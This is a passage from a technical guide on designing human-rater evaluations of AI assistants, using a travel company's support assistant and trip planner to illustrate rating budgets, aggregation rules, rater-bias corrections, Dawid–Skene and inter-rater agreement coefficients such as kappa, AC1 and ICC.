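The two groups' findings are consistent where their purposes are similar. For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five datasets in *Forest vs Tree*. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels in total, the better model had the higher accuracy 86 per cent of the time with one label per item, but 23 per cent with 250 labels on each of ten items. Many of the remaining ten-item results were presumably ties, because there were so few items.

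*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. Replacing one label with the majority of three makes the labels more accurate, which widens the expected gap between the classifiers by at most 50 per cent, whereas labelling three times as many items improves the gap relative to the noise by 73 per cent. The result can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. It also assumes that each label comes from a fresh draw from a large crowd, so it does not support using a single rater for everything.

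An operator whose score is an average penalty therefore has little reason to collect ten or more ratings per response. It has good reason to do so if it wants to know how opinion divides over each response. Suppose 30 per cent of all ratings are "rude". This could be because every customer finds the same 30 per cent of responses rude, or because 30 per cent of customers find every response rude. The operator would fix these problems in different ways, but it can't tell which one it has from a single rating per response. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their simulator to ratings of generated text by modelling the ratings each system receives, but their experiments don't test this, so their numbers are not a reliable guide for an operator.

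### A pilot to set the numbers

An operator can estimate the variances from a small crossed pilot. The travel company has six people who know enough about travel to judge itineraries. It draws 30 prompts at random from those it plans to use, and each person rates both planners' itineraries for all 30, which takes 360 ratings.

For each prompt and rater, the company subtracts the new planner's penalty from the current one's. This leaves a table with 30 rows, six columns and one difference per cell, from which it calculates three "mean squares":

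- For prompts, it averages each row and multiplies the variance of the 30 averages by 6, the number of raters.
- For raters, it averages each column and multiplies the variance of the six averages by 30, the number of prompts.
- For the residual, it takes each cell, subtracts its row average and its column average, and adds the overall average. It squares the 180 results, adds them up and divides by 29 × 5.

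Suppose the mean squares are 112, 55 and 40. The prompt and rater mean squares each contain some residual noise, which the company subtracts:

- Residual variance = 40
- Prompt variance = (112 − 40) / 6 = 12
- Rater variance = (55 − 40) / 30 = 0.5

These are variances of the difference, so they already include the factor of 2 in the earlier formula. An estimate can fall below zero by chance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative estimates while calculating the other variances, then reports them as zero. If some cells are empty, a statistics program can fit a mixed model with prompts and raters as random effects. In Kishore's simulation, deleting 3 per cent of the ratings barely changed that model's estimates.

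Next, the company decides how precise the result must be. It would replace the planner for an improvement of one point per itinerary, so it wants a standard error of at most half a point, or a variance of 0.25. With one rating per response, the variance is (12 + 40)/N + 0.5/R. That gives these numbers of prompts:

| Raters | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 624 |
| 4 | 416 |
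| 6 | 312 |
| 10 | 260 |

Using six raters instead of three halves the number of prompts needed. Adding four more raters reduces that number by only another 52, so the company settles on six raters and 312 prompts.

It then checks whether one rating per response is really the cheapest choice. If prompts take time to prepare, rating the same ones twice can save money. For a fixed budget, the best number of ratings per response is

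k = √(residual variance / prompt variance × cost of a prompt / cost of one more rater reading both responses).

Preparing a planner prompt takes 2.5 minutes, and reading both itineraries takes a rater 10 minutes, so k = √(40/12 × 0.25) = 0.9, and one rating per response is best. For the support assistant, listing the required facts takes three minutes, and so does rating both replies. With the same variances, k would be 1.8, and two ratings per response would take slightly less total time than one for the same precision.

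This kind of planning also works for automated tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 30 test questions as a pilot to divide a budget between new questions, new wordings and repeated runs.

 Its estimates favoured new questions until the remaining 170 ran out, and only then new wordings.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, also plans a 30-item pilot, but its aim is for each drawing's own score to reach a reliability of 0.75. If two raters' scores for the same drawing correlate at ρ, this takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ ratings per drawing, or 12 when ρ is 0.2. An operator needs that many ratings only if it uses the scores of individual responses, for example to check a model grader.

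### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot with only a few raters gives a poor estimate of how much raters vary. For the planner, the estimated rater variance was 0.5, with a rough 95 per cent range from zero to almost 10. In Kishore's simulated data, which had only three AI models as raters, the estimated variance in rater severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

The company should therefore use every qualified rater it can find, even if fewer would be enough according to the table. When each response gets one rating, an extra rater adds only about four hours of training. The company also recalculates the variances once half the ratings are in, and adds prompts if the standard error would otherwise be too large. It then looks only at the variances, not at which planner is ahead, so that the scores can't influence when it stops.

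If every response had only one rating, the company couldn't tell whether its raters agreed. So it keeps the 30 pilot prompts in the benchmark, provided the instructions haven't changed since, and has all six people rate 20 more towards the end, when their standards may have drifted. The other 262 prompts get one rater each. Reading the itineraries takes about 94 hours, compared with 312 if all six people rated everything. Before calculating the score, the company averages the six ratings of each shared response so that those 50 prompts don't each count six times as much as the others.

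It should choose the shared prompts at random. If it got a second opinion only when a rater marked a critical error, averaging in those opinions would make both planners look better than they are, because the second opinions would correct false alarms but never find errors that the first rater missed.

### The support assistant

By the same arithmetic, 200 conversations are far too few to compare A and B for the support assistant. If each error falls on a different prompt and the raters never make a mistake, the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 42 points, while B's lead is 10. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take almost 14,000 prompts. Oversampling refund requests would cut that number by a little under half, but extra raters wouldn't reduce it, since the calculation already assumes perfect ratings.

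The company can't afford so many prompts, so it keeps its 200. It also keeps three ratings per response for this first round, although 600 prompts with one rating each would measure the difference more precisely. Only three agents know the refund rules well enough to rate the responses, and the company doesn't yet know how closely they agree. If a response had only one rater, who missed a false refund promise, B's penalty would be 25 points too small and no one would notice.

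## Combining the ratings into one score

The travel company now has 1,200 rows of ratings and needs one score for each version of its support assistant. It first adds up the penalties in each rating, then combines the three ratings of each response. If a prompt has more than one rated response, the company combines their scores. Finally, it averages over the prompts. Each step discards information, and the company's choices at each step can change which version scores best.

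### Mean, median or maximum

Suppose one rater finds no error in a reply, the second finds a minor error and the third a critical one. With weights of 1 and 25, their penalties are 0, 1 and 25. The company can combine them in several ways, and each makes a different assumption about what the reply will cost:

| Rule | Penalty | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.67 | Each rater is equally likely to be right, or each stands for a third of the customers |
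| Median | 1 | The middle rating is right and the extreme ones are slips |
| Maximum | 25 | One rater found a real error that the other two missed |

NOHARM counts a harm as severe only if every rater calls it severe, whereas taking the maximum rating would count it as severe if one rater did.

The best rule depends on how often raters miss errors and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose each rater catches 75 per cent of false refund promises and wrongly flags one good reply in 100, and the raters slip independently. If 2 of a version's 200 replies really contain such a promise, the correct penalty for them is 50 points. On average, the rules give these results:

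| Rule | Real promises counted | Good replies wrongly penalized | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 1% | 87 |
| Median | 84% | 0.03% | 44 |
| Maximum | 98% | 3% | 196 |

Taking the maximum rating as the score flags nearly every reply that contains a promise, but it flags many more good replies by mistake, because good replies are much more common. The maximum also rises with the number of raters, so a reply with ten ratings will tend to look worse than the same reply with three.

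For errors that a written rule settles, a check by the refund manager works better than any of these methods. The manager reviews every reply that at least one rater marked as critical, then either sets all three ratings to critical or removes the mark. This catches 98 per cent of the promises and removes the false alarms. On prompt 41, the check raises B's mean penalty from 18.33 to 25, because rater 3 had graded the promise as major. For all other errors, the company uses the mean.

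### The order of the steps

If the table is complete, the company can average over raters first or over prompts first and get the same answer. With medians, the order can change the result. Suppose three raters score the same three replies, and each finds one critical error, with a penalty of 25, in a different reply. The median penalty for each reply is 0, so the total is 0. If the company instead adds up each rater's penalties first, each total is 25, and so is the median.

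Each rating has to be converted to its penalty before the ratings are averaged. If the company instead numbered its grades from 0 for no error to 3 for critical and averaged those numbers, the ratings in the first example would average 1.33, which rounds to a minor error and a penalty of 1. Averaging the grade numbers treats the step from minor to major as equal to the step from major to critical, although the first adds 4 penalty points and the second adds 20.

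The effect of a cap also depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. If one of three raters finds two critical errors, for a penalty of 50, and the other two find none, the mean penalty is 16.67. Capping each rating's penalty at 25 would reduce the mean to 8.33, while applying the same cap to the mean would not change it.

The company had one response per prompt rated. An operator that has several responses per prompt rated should average their scores for each prompt before averaging over prompts. Otherwise, a prompt with five responses will count five times as much as a prompt with one. The mean suits most products at this step because a customer receives one response at random.

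### Corrections for harsh and lenient raters

A harsh rater can make a system look bad if that rater judged more of its responses than of its rival's. Several corrections use only each rater's own average and spread:

- **Subtracting the mean:** corrected rating = rating − rater's mean + overall mean
- **Scaling:** corrected rating = rating × overall mean / rater's mean
- **z-score:** corrected rating = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

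In the company's crossed design, scaling and z-scores can change the gap between A and B, but subtracting the mean can't, because it shifts both versions' ratings by the same amount. As Riley and colleagues point out, harsh raters give larger penalties, which therefore dominate a plain average. A rater who finds twice as many errors in everything has twice as much influence on the gap. This is a fault if the rater exaggerates, but not if the other raters are missing real errors. Riley's group also tried a version of scaling that favours raters who mark more errors, hypothesising that experts seldom mark false errors but vary in how many real ones they miss. This version did little to stabilise rankings.

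z-scores have a long history with scores from 0 to 100, which people use in very different ways. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013) reports that they raised agreement between crowd workers by up to 0.144 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. They can also reorder systems. In WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English results, which Freitag and colleagues reproduce, DeepMind's system came first on raw scores and sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. Less than half a point out of 100 separated the two on raw scores. The professionals who later marked errors also preferred VolcTrans, but they put DiDi NLP, second on z-scores, near the bottom.

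Z-scores are a poor choice for penalties based on costs because they can give a minor error, such as a stiff phrase, the same weight as a critical one, such as a false refund promise. Suppose one rater finds a critical error, with a penalty of 25, in one reply out of ten and nothing in the rest. The mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5, and the reply with the error gets a z-score of (25 − 2.5) / 7.5 = 3. Another rater finds only a minor error, with a penalty of 1, in one reply out of ten. The mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the z-score is again 3.

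### When raters saw different systems

All these corrections assume that the raters saw work of similar quality. Suppose two equally strict people rate four versions of the company's trip planner, but each sees only two of them:

| Version | Rater | Average penalty | Rater's mean | Difference from rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| R | 1 | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
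| S | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The uncorrected penalties give the right order: S, Q, P, R. After subtraction, P moves from third place to first because its rater also scored R, which was very bad. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) found in simulations based on real WMT data that very good or very bad systems could change the rankings.

Operators can unintentionally compare models using different mixes of raters. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which two people who had labelled the first model's outputs did not label the second's, and the other raters did different shares of the work on each. The difference between the two models' scores then reflects both the change in quality and the change in raters.

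### A model with system, prompt and rater effects

An additive model estimates all the influences together instead of correcting one rater at a time. It extends the formula from the section on numbers of ratings with a term for the system:

penalty = overall average + system effect + prompt effect + rater effect + residual.

A statistics program chooses the effects that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Suppose lower scores are better, and rater 1 gives version P an average of 9 and version Q an average of 8, while rater 2 gives Q 11 and R 10. The plain averages are 9 for P, 9.5 for Q and 10 for R, which puts P first. But rater 2 scored Q 3 points more harshly than rater 1 did, so R would have scored 7 on rater 1's scale, and the order becomes R, Q, P. Subtracting each rater's mean would also put R first, but the gap between R and P would be 1 point instead of 2.

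The model depends entirely on this overlap. It can't correct the scores in the four-version example, because no version there was scored by both raters. An estimate in which rater 1 is 5 points harsher and P and R are each 5 points better fits that table as well as the true values do.

For grades or scale scores, educational testing has a related model, the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the odds that a rater chooses one category over the category below:

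log(probability of category *k* / probability of category *k* − 1) = response quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for *k*.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) corrected for rater effects in a set of news-summary ratings collected by OpenAI. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers, on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. On plain averages, a model called T5 scored highest among the models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and above the human summaries.

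This is better evidence that the choice of method matters than it is for any particular ranking. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately, and they could not estimate a version that included the source as an additional term from the data they had. A separate fit can show which of a source's raters were harsher than the others, but it can't show whether the whole group was harsh unless something links that source to the others. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

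Both models also give each rater a single strictness value. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that strictness may vary with what the person is rating and with the order of the work. The agent who once worked at a ticket desk is strict only about rebooking, so a single value would correct that agent's rebooking ratings too little and all the others too much. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, and don't adjust the model to hide it. An operator can do the same by rereading the responses with the largest residuals.

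### The Dawid–Skene method

When ratings are categories and raters differ in accuracy, an operator can give the accurate ones more influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where nobody knows the patient's true answer. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each response, for example from the share of raters who chose each label.
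2. Treat these guesses as correct. Estimate how common each label is and how often each rater gives each label when another is true.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for each response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is

probability that the true label is *k* ∝ share of label *k* × product over raters of (probability that this rater gives the observed label when *k* is true).

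Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two labels. Two raters answer 1, and a more accurate third rater answers 2:

| | If the true label is 1 | If the true label is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 1 answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

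The probability of label 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, even though most of the raters chose it. A rater who picks labels without regard to the item has the same numbers in both columns, so their ratings don't affect the result. A biased rater can still be informative, because the method corrects for a known bias. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per item. It assigned most labels with high certainty, including those for words on which trained annotators had low agreement.

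According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method beats a majority vote when raters have different patterns of error. This requires that each item have one true label and that the raters' mistakes be independent given that label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified but very useful version of reality.

Shared mistakes are the greater danger for an operator. Suppose three raters check 100 replies for false refund promises. All three flag the same 10, and rater 3 flags another 4. Raters 1 and 2 are using last year's rules, which allowed those 4 promises. The method starts from the majority vote, which gives 10 false promises. It then estimates that raters 1 and 2 never err and that rater 3 wrongly flags 4 of the other 90 replies. Recalculating the labels changes nothing, so the method stops there. It misses 4 false promises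 and attributes every error to the only rater who knew the current rules.

Known answers can prevent this. Ruan and colleagues have experts label a random part of an organisation's past data. They then estimate each rater's error rates, holding those labels fixed, and apply the rates to new ratings. In one of their datasets, seven raters' agreement with the experts ranged from below 0.4 to above 0.8, but a majority vote would have counted them equally. The travel company could use the manager's rulings in the same way, as long as the manager also ruled on some replies that nobody had flagged.

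Difficult items cause a milder version of the same problem, because raters tend to miss the same things. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad and how easily raters can guess it. The original method also ignores the order of grades, so it doesn't assume that raters are more likely to confuse minor with major than minor with critical. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) shows that with *K* labels, the original method has to estimate *K*(*K* − 1) error rates per rater. The company's four labels (none, minor, major and critical) would require 12 per rater, some of them for critical errors, of which there are only two. The company therefore doesn't use the method, which suits operators with thousands of simple labels from many raters of unknown skill.

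### When there is no single right answer

There may be no single right answer to whether a refusal sounds rude, unlike whether the company owes a refund. If a third of customers would find the refusal rude, a rater who marks it as rude has not made a mistake. The Dawid–Skene method would still pick the more probable label and count the minority's answers as errors when estimating each rater's error rate.

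A mean penalty includes minority ratings but hides how the raters disagree. Suppose five raters each find one major error in a reply, for a mean of 5. In another reply, four raters find nothing and one finds a critical error, which also gives a mean of 5. The first reply clearly needs fixing. For the second, the company should check whether the lone rater misread it or noticed something the others missed.

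*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing literature that keeps the whole distribution of labels, on the grounds that a single majority label can discard meaningful structure. Pandita and colleagues similarly argue for releasing the separate responses, since merging them treats disagreement as noise. Not all disagreement is worth keeping, however, because some of it comes from annotation errors. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) distinguishes these errors from acceptable variation and describes an approach in which annotators explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether the labels are valid.

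The travel company therefore corrects only the ratings that contradict a written rule. It leaves the tone ratings unchanged, uses their mean in the score, and reports the share of raters who objected to the tone. It would need more than three raters to measure that share well.

### Dividing by length

Longer texts have more room for errors, so many translation schemes divide the penalty by the number of words. The LQM score of Magdy and colleagues is

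score = 100 × (1 − penalty / words), with a minimum of 0.

A 60-word reply with one major and one minor error has a penalty of 6 and scores 90. If the assistant adds 60 words of harmless filler, the penalty is still 6 but the score rises to 95, even though the customer gets the same two errors and has more to read.

In translation, the source text largely determines the length of the output, so a system has little to gain from padding, but length and score can still be related. In Egyptian Arabic-to-English, all six models that Magdy's team tested scored higher on sentences of more than 22 words than on those of 14 or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0 on the longer sentences and 66.1 on the shorter ones. Short sentences may be harder because they offer less context, but one error also lowers the score more when there are fewer words to divide by.

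Because scores have a minimum of 0, the order of the steps matters again. Suppose one 20-word reply contains two critical errors and another of the same length contains none. Scored separately, they get 0 and 100, for an average of 50. If the company first adds up all the penalties and all the words, the result is 100 × (1 − 50/40) = −25, which is raised to 0. Magdy and colleagues calculated scores both ways. In English-to-Egyptian, Cohere's Command-R7B scored 35.89 when they averaged over sentences and 9.9 when they pooled the totals. Most of the other models in that direction moved by less than 4 points, and the ranking of the six stayed the same. In two of the five directions they report, a pair of models swapped places.

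An operator should divide the penalty by length only if its costs depend on length, as when an editor charges by the word. The travel company pays for repeat calls and refunds per conversation, so it uses the undivided penalty. If customers complain that replies are too long, it can count padding as a minor error.

### Weighting prompts and handling gaps

The company's 200 prompts match its traffic, so each prompt counts equally in the average. If the company had oversampled some groups of prompts, the average would need the traffic weights described in the section on choosing prompts. Weighting every group equally would suit a test of whether a system is good at every task, but it would not estimate the company's costs.

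The traffic shares need as much scrutiny as the error weights. B does worse than A on refund requests but better on everything else. If refund requests rose from 10 per cent of traffic to more than about 12 per cent, as could happen in any week of airline strikes, A would score higher overall.

Some ratings will be missing, and these must not be counted as penalties of 0. Averaging only the remaining ratings can also mislead. If the strictest rater runs out of time before reaching the last 50 of B's replies, B's average penalty falls even though its replies are the same. The simplest remedy is to drop that rater's ratings of A on the same prompts too. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) does this for notes that people and language models wrote to correct posts on X. The models' notes tended to appear later and collected fewer ratings, so the researchers kept only ratings from people who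 had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The alternative is to fit the additive model, which uses all the ratings but relies on its assumptions to make up for the missing ones.

If version B times out on a prompt and gives no response, the customer gets no help and will probably contact staff, at $8 per contact. Each point represents $0.80, so the company gives that prompt a penalty of 10 points. Leaving the prompt out would raise the scores of versions that fail on hard questions.

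### Converting the penalty to a 0–100 scale

Managers often want a score out of 100 on which higher is better. The usual conversion is

score = 100 × (1 − average penalty / penalty that scores 0).

The choice of zero point affects how large a difference looks. Version A averages 0.55 penalty points per conversation and version B averages 0.50. If a penalty of 25 scores 0, the versions get 97.8 and 98.0, which look almost identical. If a penalty of 2 scores 0, they get 72.5 and 75.0. It is better to set the zero at a penalty that has a practical meaning. The company uses 10 points, the cost of one contact with staff. On this scale, A scores 94.5 and B scores 95.0, and a score of 0 means that a version's errors cost as much as having every customer contact staff.

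The company converts only the final average and lets the scores of single replies fall below 0. If it raised negative reply scores to 0, a critical error would subtract 10 points instead of 25, an unintended change to its weight. With each error on a different prompt, B's total penalty would fall from 100 to 70, its score would rise to 96.5, and its lead over A would grow from 0.5 to 2.0.

It also avoids setting 0 and 100 at the worst and best systems in the test, because every score would then change whenever a new system was added.

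### What to publish beside the score

A score out of 100 conceals almost everything that a reader would need to check it. The company publishes the counts with it:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Average penalty per conversation | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Estimated cost of errors per conversation | $0.44 | $0.40 |
| Minor errors in 200 conversations | 60 | 20 |
| Major errors in 200 conversations | 10 | 6 |
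| Critical errors in 200 conversations | 0 | 2 |

The counts are averages over the three raters. The raters made 180 minor and 30 major marks on A's replies, and 60 minor, 18 major and 6 critical marks on B's. Below the table, the company gives the weights (1, 5 and 25), the cost estimates behind them, the break-even point and the confidence interval. It also states the aggregation rule in full: "We added the penalties in each rating, corrected ratings that contradicted the refund rules, took the mean of three raters and averaged over 200 prompts with equal weight. We did not adjust for length or for rater strictness."

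Readers who have the counts and the rule can apply their own weights. A business whose false promises cost four times as much would use a critical weight of 100, which gives a penalty of 110 for A and 250 for B. Freitag and colleagues released their error marks partly because different uses of a translation need different scores.

Readers need the raw ratings, not just counts, to try another aggregation rule or look for an unusual rater. The data should have one row per rating, with the original grade kept beside any correction. Each rater should have an anonymous code that stays the same throughout. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluation data often lack such codes, so nobody can tell whether the harsh ratings came from one person or many.

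Publishing everything would expose the prompts. Secure examinations face the same problem. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), their administrators publish the specifications and evidence of validity but not the live questions or answer keys. The travel company can likewise release its ratings with each prompt identified by number and group, include a few retired prompts as examples, and keep the text of the others private.

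## Measuring whether the raters agree

Each response's score is the mean of three agents' ratings, which doesn't show how closely the agents agreed. The travel company measures agreement on the agents' original ratings, because the manager's later corrections make all three ratings match on every critical error.

### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters gave the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs whose labels match. On prompt 41, two raters called B's promise critical and one called it major, so one pair in three agreed.

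Raw agreement is high whenever one label is very common. Two raters who each flag a random 6 per cent of replies will agree on about 89 per cent of them, because both leave most replies unflagged. Most coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than the expected amount, and a negative number means less. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate the expected agreement:

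| Coefficient | Raters | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Sum over labels of (rater 1's share × rater 2's share) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, with equally many ratings per response | Sum over labels of (overall share)² |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Sum over labels of overall share × (1 − overall share), divided by the number of labels minus 1 |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

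alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same response. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole table. For plain labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels in a complete table, alpha differs from Fleiss-type kappa only by a small-sample adjustment.

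### Grades and scores

All these formulas, with plain labels, treat a disagreement between minor and critical as no worse than one between minor and major. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average weight of observed disagreements / average weight expected by chance).

Linear weights count the steps between two grades, and quadratic weights square that number. AC2 is the weighted form of AC1. In *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical answers for patients in Bangladesh, two doctors graded models' answers on a five-point scale from completely incorrect to completely correct. The doctors gave the same grade 62.5 per cent of the time and were within one step 93.8 per cent of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.76.

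The usual weights assume that grades are equally spaced, but the company's grades are not. Alpha can be calculated with any measure of distance, so the company can use the squared difference in penalty points. This distance is 1 between no error and a minor error, and 400 between a major error and a critical one.

For penalties and other numbers, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates reliability directly and has two main forms:

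- consistency = response variance / (response variance + residual variance)
- absolute agreement = response variance / (response variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Suppose one rater gives three itineraries from the trip planner 5, 10 and 15 penalty points, and another gives them 10, 15 and 20. The consistency is 1 because the raters always differ by 5 points, but that difference lowers the absolute agreement to 0.67. As with relative and absolute error, consistency is enough for comparing versions that the same people rated, while estimating dollar amounts requires absolute agreement.

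Either form can describe a single rating or an average of k ratings. Averaging divides the rater and residual variances by k. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, lists six common variants, written ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1), ICC(3,1) and the same three with k as the second number. The first number is 1 if different people rated each response, 2 for absolute agreement among raters who stand for a larger pool, and 3 for consistency among these particular raters. If a report gives "an ICC of 0.8" without naming the variant, readers can't tell which of the six it is.

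The choice of coefficient depends mostly on the form of the ratings:

| Ratings | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Labels without an order, complete table | Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more |
| Labels without an order, some ratings missing | Alpha |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa for two raters, alpha with a suitable distance for more |
| Scores or penalties | ICC |
| Highlighted text | Overlap between the highlights |
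| Any of these with one very common label | The same coefficient, plus agreement on the rare label |

An operator that wants a single coefficient for labels, grades and scores can use alpha, as long as it reports the distance.

### When errors are rare

Suppose two of the company's raters check 100 old replies for critical errors only:

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
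| Rater 1 flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies. The coefficients give very different impressions of that agreement:

| Measure | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Not used | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement: 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 | (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Disagreement: 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113 | 1 − 0.08 / 0.113 = 0.29 |
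| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement: 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113 | (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91 |

The alpha calculation uses the 12 flags and 188 non-flags among all 200 ratings. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.29. Kappa measures agreement above a chance level of 89 per cent, whereas AC1 uses a chance level of 11 per cent.

The low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe kappa as biased under such conditions. Gwet objects that kappa's expected agreement can come close to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which he co-wrote. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Raters who see 90 harmless replies are not choosing at random, so it seems harsh to treat nearly all of their agreement as luck.

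The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters can't find the errors. If each rater had flagged 6 replies at random, kappa would be about 0 and AC1 about 0.87. Menzner and Leidner point out this property and cite work by Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured and doesn't fix kappa. Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that looked for debt terms in company filings. Changing which documents counted raised kappa and lowered AC1 for all six pairs of systems.

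Agreement on harmless replies can be useful. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of defects, whose job includes confirming that a defect is absent. The company also benefits from knowing that 90 replies are probably safe. But it hired these raters to catch false promises, and the low kappa is the better warning that they may not be catching them.

The manager needs the counts for the flagged replies as well as the coefficients. The raters flagged ten replies between them, but only two were flagged by both. When one rater flagged a reply, the other did so only a third of the time. If every flag is right and the raters miss errors independently, then each catches about a third of the errors, and the 100 replies contain about 18 errors, of which both raters missed 8. If only the two shared flags are right, then two thirds of each rater's flags are false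 alarms. The manager can check which flags are right by reading the ten flagged replies.

The company assumed that each of the three raters catches 75 per cent of false promises, so it expected the manager's review of critical flags to catch 98 per cent. If each rater catches only a third, the three will flag 70 per cent between them, and the manager will never see the rest.

With so few flags, kappa is also imprecise. If rater 2 had placed one of the flags that rater 1 didn't share on a reply that rater 1 had flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47. A rough 95 per cent interval around 0.29 runs from −0.07 to 0.65.

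### Published cases of high agreement and low kappa

Ahmed and colleagues ran into the same problem when they checked the doctors' reference answers for their benchmark. Two other doctors judged whether each of 2,000 answers was adequate. Both accepted 1,804 answers, both rejected 4, and they split on 192. Agreement was 90.4 per cent, kappa was −0.011 and AC1 was 0.894.

The kappa contains some information, although the researchers call it uninformative here because 95 per cent of the judgements were positive. They add that they don't claim high agreement beyond chance. Two doctors who each rejected a random 5 per cent of 2,000 answers would reject about 5 of the same answers, and these doctors had 4 rejections in common. Random rejections would also give an AC1 of 0.895, almost exactly the published figure. The doctors may have rejected good answers by mistake, or each may have caught different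 bad ones. The researchers cautiously kept only the 1,804 answers that both doctors accepted, but if each doctor caught only a few of the bad answers, some will have passed both.

Kappa can also be 0 or undefined when raters agree on nearly every item. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored models on a list of attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. If one rater gives every item the same score, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is 0. If both raters give every item that same score, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. The company would get an undefined kappa for critical errors in version A, which had none. It should report "no critical flags from any rater" and leave the coefficient out.

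Ordered grades have the same difficulty. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used AC2 for quality ratings because one grade made up the great majority of them, which made weighted kappa erratic. For counts that were well spread out, weighted kappa worked normally and was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

The company follows Menzner and Leidner's advice to choose a main coefficient before seeing any results and to publish the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. An operator that calculates several coefficients and publishes only the highest can make almost any panel appear to agree well. The company also publishes the number of replies that one, two and three raters flagged as critical.

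### The reliability of an average

The coefficients so far describe single ratings, but the company's scores are averages. Random differences between raters partly cancel in an average, so it is more reliable than the ratings that went into it. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

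With the variances given earlier for the trip planner, 16 for itineraries and 24 for the residual, the consistency of one rating is 16 / (16 + 24) = 0.40. The averages are more reliable:

| Ratings per itinerary | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
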